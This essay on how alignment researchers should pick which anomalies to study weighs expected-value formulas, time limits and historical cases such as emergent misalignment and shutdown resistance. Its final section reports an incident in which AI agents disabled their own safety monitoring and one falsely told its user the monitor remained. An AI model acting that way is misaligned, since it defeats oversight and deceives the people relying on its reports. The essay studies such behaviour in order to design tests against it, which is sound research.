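Much of the argument depends on how unequal the returns from research are, how much time is left, and how often a finding about one model applies to later ones, none of which is well known.

Because curiosity-driven projects differ greatly in value, past results are a poor guide to their average value. Suppose, for illustration, that each project has a 1 in 500 chance of being worth 1,000 directed projects and is otherwise worth nothing. On average, it is worth two directed projects. But researchers who tried 50 of them would have about a 90% chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that curiosity was a waste of time. If one of the 50 succeeded, the projects would appear to be worth 20 directed ones each, ten times the true average.

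Delays can reverse the comparison. Suppose the benefits of curiosity-driven projects arrive at random with a median wait of nine years, the same as for directed science in Hindsight, while directed projects produce theirs immediately. The table gives the average value of a curiosity-driven project, counting only benefits that arrive in time, on a scale where a directed project is worth 1.

| Years left | If every finding still applies | If half of the findings still apply |
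|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1.57 | 0.79 |

With these numbers, curiosity-driven research is the better choice only if more than nine years remain and most findings carry over. The assumptions favour directed work because they leave out the possibility that it, too, could take years or become obsolete. If a breakthrough were worth 10,000 directed projects instead of 1,000, curiosity-driven research would be the better choice in every row.

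The two sides do disagree about how much short timelines should shape research. The DeepMind team bases its advice partly on the possibility that AI as capable as people will arrive soon, and Nanda told Wiblin that full understanding would probably come too late, because competition will push companies to deploy such systems first. Ngo thinks that considering only plans that could work within ten years creates a sense of scarcity that is bad for science. Testing explanations with large numbers of AI agents, as Cammarata proposes, could speed up curiosity-driven research, but agents could speed up directed projects as well.

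The DeepMind researchers expect the first dangerous systems to resemble today's language models, so they recommend studying the most advanced models available. They concede that much of what interpretability researchers learn does not carry over to other models, but name superposition as a topic that has stayed relevant for years and across model designs. They think most of the safety value of work on current models comes from learning which methods work, since facts about one model are less likely to hold for the next.

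## How to choose which anomalies to pursue

Researchers will notice more anomalies than they have time to study. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, wrote in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a scientist who stops to examine every anomaly will seldom do significant work. He asked what makes some anomalies seem worth a concerted effort, and thought there was "probably no fully general answer". But he and others have suggested some tests, and researchers can apply most of them before they know what studying an anomaly will reveal.

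### Contradicting a theory or blocking its use

Kuhn found several reasons why scientists had taken particular anomalies seriously. Some anomalies contradict a basic generalisation. For example, the question of whether moving bodies drag the ether, the substance then thought to carry light, troubled physicists who accepted Maxwell's theory. Others hinder an important application. Small errors in Ptolemy's astronomy had no obvious deeper meaning, but they made calendars harder to design. An old nuisance can also become urgent when techniques improve, as odd changes in weight did once chemists had better ways to study gases.

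An anomaly can be worth pursuing because it contradicts an important theory or because it obstructs practical work, and both reasons apply to alignment. Emergent misalignment contradicted the assumption that training on a narrow task has narrow effects. Attention sinks stopped Xiao's group from limiting a chatbot's memory, though they contradicted no important theory.

Kuhn was explaining how scientific crises begin, not advising on what to study, and in some of his examples physicists lost little by setting an anomaly aside. For sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point where its orbit comes closest to the Earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Clairaut showed that the law was fine and the mathematics had been wrong. The predicted speed of sound was also wrong for a long time, until experiments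 on heat, done for a quite different purpose, resolved the error.

Waiting is riskier in alignment, because companies keep releasing new systems. Even so, Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks it is usually best to wait for more capable models if today's offer only very poor stand-ins for a future danger.

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described a type of observation that leads to new theories, which he called an "unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum" (quoted in Foster and Ellis, 2014, *Serendipity and its study*). An observation is unanticipated if it turns up during research on something else, anomalous if it conflicts with theory or established facts, and strategic if it has implications for a general theory.

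Only the last condition helps much with choosing, because most of the oddities researchers want to pursue already meet the other two. It is also the hardest to judge early. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins looked trivial, and no one could see that the observation was strategic until OpenAI investigated and found that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy setting.

### Reasons to investigate and reasons to believe

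A researcher can have good reason to investigate an idea that is probably false. Philosophers of science distinguish an idea's pursuit-worthiness, or whether it merits investigation, from the evidence that it is true. Foster and Ellis trace part of Merton's thinking to the philosopher Charles Peirce, who used the word "abduction" for forming a hypothesis to explain a surprising fact and entertaining it, which doesn't require believing it. *Kuhn, Pedagogy, and Practice* makes a related point about paradigms, the shared examples and methods that guide a science. Kuhn was more interested in how a paradigm guides future research, though many readers treat it as a theory that scientists test and confirm.

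A rough formula for the value of testing an idea is

value = (chance that the idea is right) × (benefit of finding out) − (cost of the test)

An unlikely idea can be better to test than a likely one if confirming it would save much more work. Suppose an idea has a 5% chance of being right and confirming it would save other researchers 200 weeks. A two-week test would then save an expected 0.05 × 200 − 2 = 8 weeks. If another idea is 90% likely to be right but would save only one week, the same test would lose about one week, since 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1.

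This formula can justify almost anything if the imagined benefit is large enough. An idea with a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 weeks also comes out at 8. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that nobody can predict precisely how useful research will be, but argue that a noisy estimate is still better than a random choice, and that funders and researchers already rely on such estimates. Their argument is reasonable when the benefit is specific, such as repairing an audit that has stopped working, but much less convincing when the benefit is a possible revolution in the understanding of intelligence.

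### An explanation based on prime numbers

Jeffares and van der Schaar are more concerned with which explanations to pursue. They want researchers to use odd phenomena to revise broad theories of deep learning, and warn against narrow explanations that fit only the phenomenon in question. To show how easy it is to produce a narrow explanation, they invented a spoof theory that training might subtly favour prime numbers because of hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data. They rounded every parameter in a network to the nearest whole number and counted the primes. In experiments on double descent and grokking, this count closely tracked test performance, even though it didn't use the test data.

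The real reason is that parameters change in size, and neither 0 nor 1 is prime. If a network's parameters start between −0.1 and 0.1, they all round to 0. A parameter must reach 1.5 before it rounds to 2, the smallest prime. In the grokking experiment, the parameters grew late in training, at about the time test accuracy rose. In the double descent experiment, the larger networks also had more parameters to count.

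The prime count accurately describes these experiments and covers two famous anomalies, but a developer couldn't improve a network by controlling its primes. Jeffares and van der Schaar add that even an explanation based on the real cause, parameter size, might not be useful.

When deciding whether to keep working on an explanation, it is therefore better to test its predictions in a situation that nobody used to develop it than to rely on how well it fits the original data. The efficiency theory of grokking passed this test when it predicted ungrokking. Jeffares and van der Schaar's checklist includes other questions, such as whether the phenomenon occurs outside artificial settings, which assumptions it challenges, and whether the choice of metric could have produced it.

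They make an exception for anomalies that cause trouble in real systems, where a narrow explanation may be enough. The explanation of glitch tokens is an example.

### Two weeks and one extension

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by a DeepMind team, gives the most specific rules for exploratory projects. It advises researchers to start in a setting that resembles important aspects of future systems and looks useful for several reasons, so that the work doesn't depend on one theory of how it will help. Examples are the computations of reasoning models and real cases of deception by deployed models. It also favours settings that few people have explored.

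Toy models, very small language models and models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw do not qualify. The team thinks it is too easy to spend months on quirks of such models that will not generalise. It still thinks great projects of this kind are possible, but expects them to have a more convincing connection to safety.

Researchers then follow their curiosity for a period set in advance. The DeepMind team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, and calls this target ambitious. Every few days, the researchers ask what they have found and whether they are stuck on something unproductive. At the end, they try to validate their insight on a proxy task, which they may choose after they have the insight. If they have no such task but want to continue, they should extend the period only once, by a fixed amount of time.

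Validation should not depend entirely on interpretability's own concepts. For example, a researcher may find a feature whose description suggests that it represents awareness of being tested. The DeepMind team considers this weaker evidence than showing that a model blackmails people more often when steered with a vector made from test-related prompts.

In one project the team supervised, for example, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model's predictions with those of its base model, token by token. The predictions differed greatly in only a few places, mainly at the start of sentences such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders. The base model also reconsidered fairly well when they had it continue from "Wait". They guessed that it already had the ability to reconsider but didn't use it at the right times. To test this, they had the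 base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to reconsider. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The team developed these rules partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 working on them and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations using few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. The team learned much more once it tried the autoencoders on practical tasks.

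Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more loosely. According to the DeepMind post, the team's repair of the Sonnet 4.5 audit began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. In another project, which Lindsey supervised, the researchers started with the question "What is the Assistant?" and spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They had an objective task only after they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent its assistant character. They could then test whether strengthening this direction makes a model harder to jailbreak.

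Under a strict two-week limit with one two-week extension, that project might have ended too early. The DeepMind team acknowledges that starting with a proxy task might have led nowhere. But it thinks Lindsey's team can relax the rules because that team is among the first to look inside each new Anthropic model, can search private training records, and has unusually good judgement about which leads to follow. Many other researchers lack these advantages, and someone who studies an old open model can't expect to come across important discoveries as often.

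### When short trials beat one long project

The case for a time limit depends on how quickly a productive anomaly can be recognised. Suppose that 1 anomaly in 10 is productive and that a researcher has 20 weeks. The researcher could give ten anomalies a two-week trial each, or spend all 20 weeks on one. The average number of productive anomalies the trials find is

number of trials × share that are productive × chance of recognising a productive one

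Suppose one anomaly in ten is productive, and a researcher has 20 weeks. If two weeks is enough to recognise a productive anomaly 60% of the time, a researcher who spends two weeks on each of ten anomalies will find 10 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.6 productive ones on average. A researcher who spends all 20 weeks on one anomaly will find 0.1 on average, even if 20 weeks is always enough to recognise a productive one, because nine times out of ten the chosen anomaly will be unproductive.

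| Chance of recognising a productive anomaly in two weeks | Found by ten short trials | Found by one long project |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Which plan is better depends on whether two weeks reveals at least a tenth as much as 20 weeks would, so at 5% the long project is better. The share of anomalies that are productive doesn't affect the comparison, because it multiplies both sides equally.

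The single extension helps with anomalies whose value takes longer to recognise. If the chance of recognising a productive anomaly is 5% after two weeks but 30% after four, five four-week trials yield an average of 0.15 productive anomalies (5 × 0.1 × 0.3), which is again more than the long project yields.

This calculation overstates the value of short trials because it counts recognising a promising anomaly as success, and a useful result takes further work. Suppose the follow-up takes another ten weeks. The researcher must then recognise a promising anomaly in one of the first five trials. If they recognise such anomalies 60% of the time, the chance of this is 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%, still well above the long project's 10%. If the follow-up takes 18 weeks, there is time for only one trial, so the chance of success falls to 6% and the long project is better.

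Unproductive anomalies can also look promising. If each has a 20% chance of looking promising, only a quarter of the promising trials will involve a productive anomaly. A researcher who spends ten weeks on the first promising result would then succeed about 19% of the time. Short trials are still better, but by less than in the simple calculation.

The calculation also shows why Lindsey's team might sensibly use looser limits. If researchers recognise 60% of productive anomalies within two weeks, a strict two-week rule makes them abandon the other 40%. They would wrongly drop 1 project in 25 when a tenth of all anomalies are productive, but 1 in 5 if half of the anomalies in a new frontier model were productive.

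Nobody has measured these chances for alignment research, and they probably differ greatly between anomalies. Betley's team saw a clearly misaligned answer soon after it began questioning its model. Polysemantic neurons were easy to find, but took years to turn into a research tool. A time limit would have harmed that work unless researchers had accepted early signs that the problem mattered as a reason to continue. The anomalies that take longest to understand may also be the most valuable. If so, counting each productive anomaly equally understates the value of long projects.

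*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* warns against dismissing a field too early, noting that people once mocked neural network research as a dead end. But one example cannot show how often such judgements are wrong.

### Scoring the earlier cases

One way to check such rules is to apply them to past anomalies, using only what people knew when they first saw each one. The table does this with five tests based on the proposals above, counting "yes" as 1 and "partly" as half. The scores are judgements, and other people would score some anomalies differently.

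| Anomaly and first sighting | Repeatable in current models | Cheap next experiment | Conflicts with a belief safety work relies on | Testable prediction | Few others at work | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Polysemantic neurons, before 2020 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | 3.5 |
| Grokking, by 2022 | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | 2.5 |
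| Attention sinks, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | 4.5 |
| Massive activations, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Emergent misalignment, late 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Lottery tickets, 2018 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3.5 |
| Double descent, 2019 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | 3.5 |
| Glitch tokens, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | 4.5 |
| Shutdown resistance, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 4.5 |

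The total score is nearly the same for the successes and the rest. The first six anomalies average 4.1, and the last four, which led to little or had a mundane explanation, average 4.0.

The column about safety beliefs better predicts which anomalies helped alignment. The four with a full "yes" in that column led to stricter testing of defences, sparse autoencoders, inoculation prompting and a useful control for shutdown tests. The others mostly led to explanations or engineering uses. Ten cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that researchers should give this test more weight than the other four.

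#### Successes the rules might reject

Grokking has the lowest score because it appeared only in small networks trained on artificial tables, and at first nobody had a theory that predicted anything about it. The DeepMind team's rule against toy models would probably have excluded it too. Researchers would have missed a thorough explanation of grokking and Nanda's progress measures, but this would have made little difference to practical safety so far.

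Superposition is a harder case for the rule. The polysemantic neurons came from a real image network, and Elhage and colleagues used toy models only to explain them. They needed a network with known features, which would probably meet the DeepMind team's higher standard for using toy models. The rule makes more sense for choosing an anomaly than for choosing how to study it.

The rule could also have excluded emergent misalignment. Betley's team had trained a modern model on contrived data, so a strict reviewer might have compared it to the deliberately flawed models that the rule excludes. The DeepMind team now gives stopping emergent misalignment without changing the training data as an example of a good proxy task, but somebody first had to discover the phenomenon in an artificial setting.

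#### Failures the rules would admit

Glitch tokens pass nearly every test. They appeared in a leading commercial model, took very few resources to study, and nobody else was studying them. A researcher could not have told from this that the explanation would apply only to such tokens. Asking Jeffares and van der Schaar's question about broader theories would have helped, but only after someone had found an explanation.

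Shutdown resistance also scores highly. In Gemini it turned out to be mostly confusion, but it was still a good choice because DeepMind's researchers found this out with little effort. A high score justifies spending two weeks on an anomaly, but not a year.

#### How hindsight changes the marks

It is hard to give these marks without hindsight. Betley's first evidence was a low self-rating and one misaligned answer, from a model that still refused to give a napalm recipe. A sceptic at the time could fairly have answered "no" for repeatability and "partly" for a testable prediction. Betley's score would then fall from 5 to 3.5, and the average for the six successes to 3.8, below the average for the other four.

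The column about safety beliefs is probably the most affected. In 2011, little safety work relied on the belief that image networks see what humans see. That belief looks important now partly because adversarial examples showed it to be false.

Published accounts make the problem worse by tidying up how discoveries happened. Foster and Ellis quote Merton's complaint that scientific papers leave out the false starts, mistakes and happy accidents. Faraday wrote that he had deliberately not described his results in the way he obtained them. Foster and Ellis also report Campanario's study of 205 highly cited papers, in which only 17 authors mentioned any serendipity. Accidents may be rarer than the famous stories suggest, or scientists may prefer not to mention them.

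A fairer test would use scores that researchers recorded before they knew the results. A laboratory could score every anomaly its staff reported, briefly investigate some low-scoring ones anyway, and compare the outcomes a few years later. Without those investigations, the laboratory couldn't estimate how many good anomalies its scoring had rejected.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

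A case from October 2026 avoids the problem of hindsight because it is still unresolved. In ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI describes two incidents in which AI agents weakened systems monitoring for misbehaviour. One suppressed alerts to the security team and the other removed a monitoring component. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguard, then treated routine instructions as permission to weaken it. One agent falsely told the user that it had left the monitor in place.

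OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents kept trying too hard to finish their tasks. The company was developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring, but did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" of the behaviour.

The incidents easily pass Kuhn's tests. Developers who let agents work unsupervised rely on monitors staying on, so an agent that switches one off undermines both a basic assumption and an important application. The incidents pass Merton's tests less clearly. Safety researchers had long expected some AI systems to try to avoid oversight, so the behaviour was not wholly unanticipated, but it was surprising that ordinary instructions seem to have been enough to cause it. If agents often interpret instructions this way, the finding would be strategic, because it would also apply to other safeguards.

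The case scores about 3.5 on the five tests in the table. It conflicts with a belief that safety work relies on, it suggests testable predictions, and the next experiment would take few resources. It gets half a mark for repeatability because two incidents don't show whether the behaviour occurs reliably, and none for neglect because OpenAI is already investigating.

Glitch tokens scored 4.5, yet few safety researchers would choose to study them over agents that disable their monitors. Simply adding up the marks is flawed because it gives a lack of competition as much weight as a threat to monitoring. The formula for the value of a test handles this better because it accounts for the very large benefit of preventing agents from disabling their monitors.

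Researchers could test whether the agents are merely over-persistent or tend to avoid oversight by giving them many tasks in which following an instruction too literally means removing some component. In half of the tasks the component would be a safety monitor, and in the other half an equally complicated tool unrelated to oversight. Agents that are merely over-persistent should remove both about equally often, while agents that tend to avoid oversight should remove the monitor more often. If agents remove the component in around 5% of tasks, 1,000 tasks of each kind would be enough to detect a difference of about three percentage points fairly reliably.

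Another experiment could add a sentence saying that monitoring takes priority over the task, much as DeepMind's researchers did for shutdown. If confusion about priorities is the cause, the behaviour should nearly disappear. That result still wouldn't explain the false denial. To test whether the denial is related to monitoring, researchers could check how often agents give false accounts of harmless changes they have made.

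These experiments would fit into two weeks if the behaviour is common enough. But if it happens only once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 runs would have about a 10% chance of showing it. Researchers would do better to start with the exact circumstances of the recorded incidents, which OpenAI can reproduce much more easily than outsiders. They would also need to check that the agents did not recognise the tasks as tests.

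Two weeks without success would not be a good reason to drop this case. The DeepMind team says that people can treat its limit as a check-in and deliberately decide to continue, which suits an anomaly with such serious consequences. OpenAI also doesn't need a full explanation before it acts, and says it is already working to make monitoring harder for models to disable. That repair is worth making even if nobody learns anything about agents in general from it. But it would protect only the monitor, while an explanation of how agents decide what an instruction permits might let researchers predict which other safeguards they will weaken.

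OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, may make it easier to judge which anomalies to pursue. It describes how the company will track, investigate and disclose unexpected or concerning behaviour, and was released with six reports of such behaviour from the previous six months. Because OpenAI can publish reports before anyone knows which behaviours will matter, researchers could rate the likely importance of each one now and check their ratings later. But OpenAI decides what to report, so it will probably leave out oddities that seem too minor, as the goblins once did.
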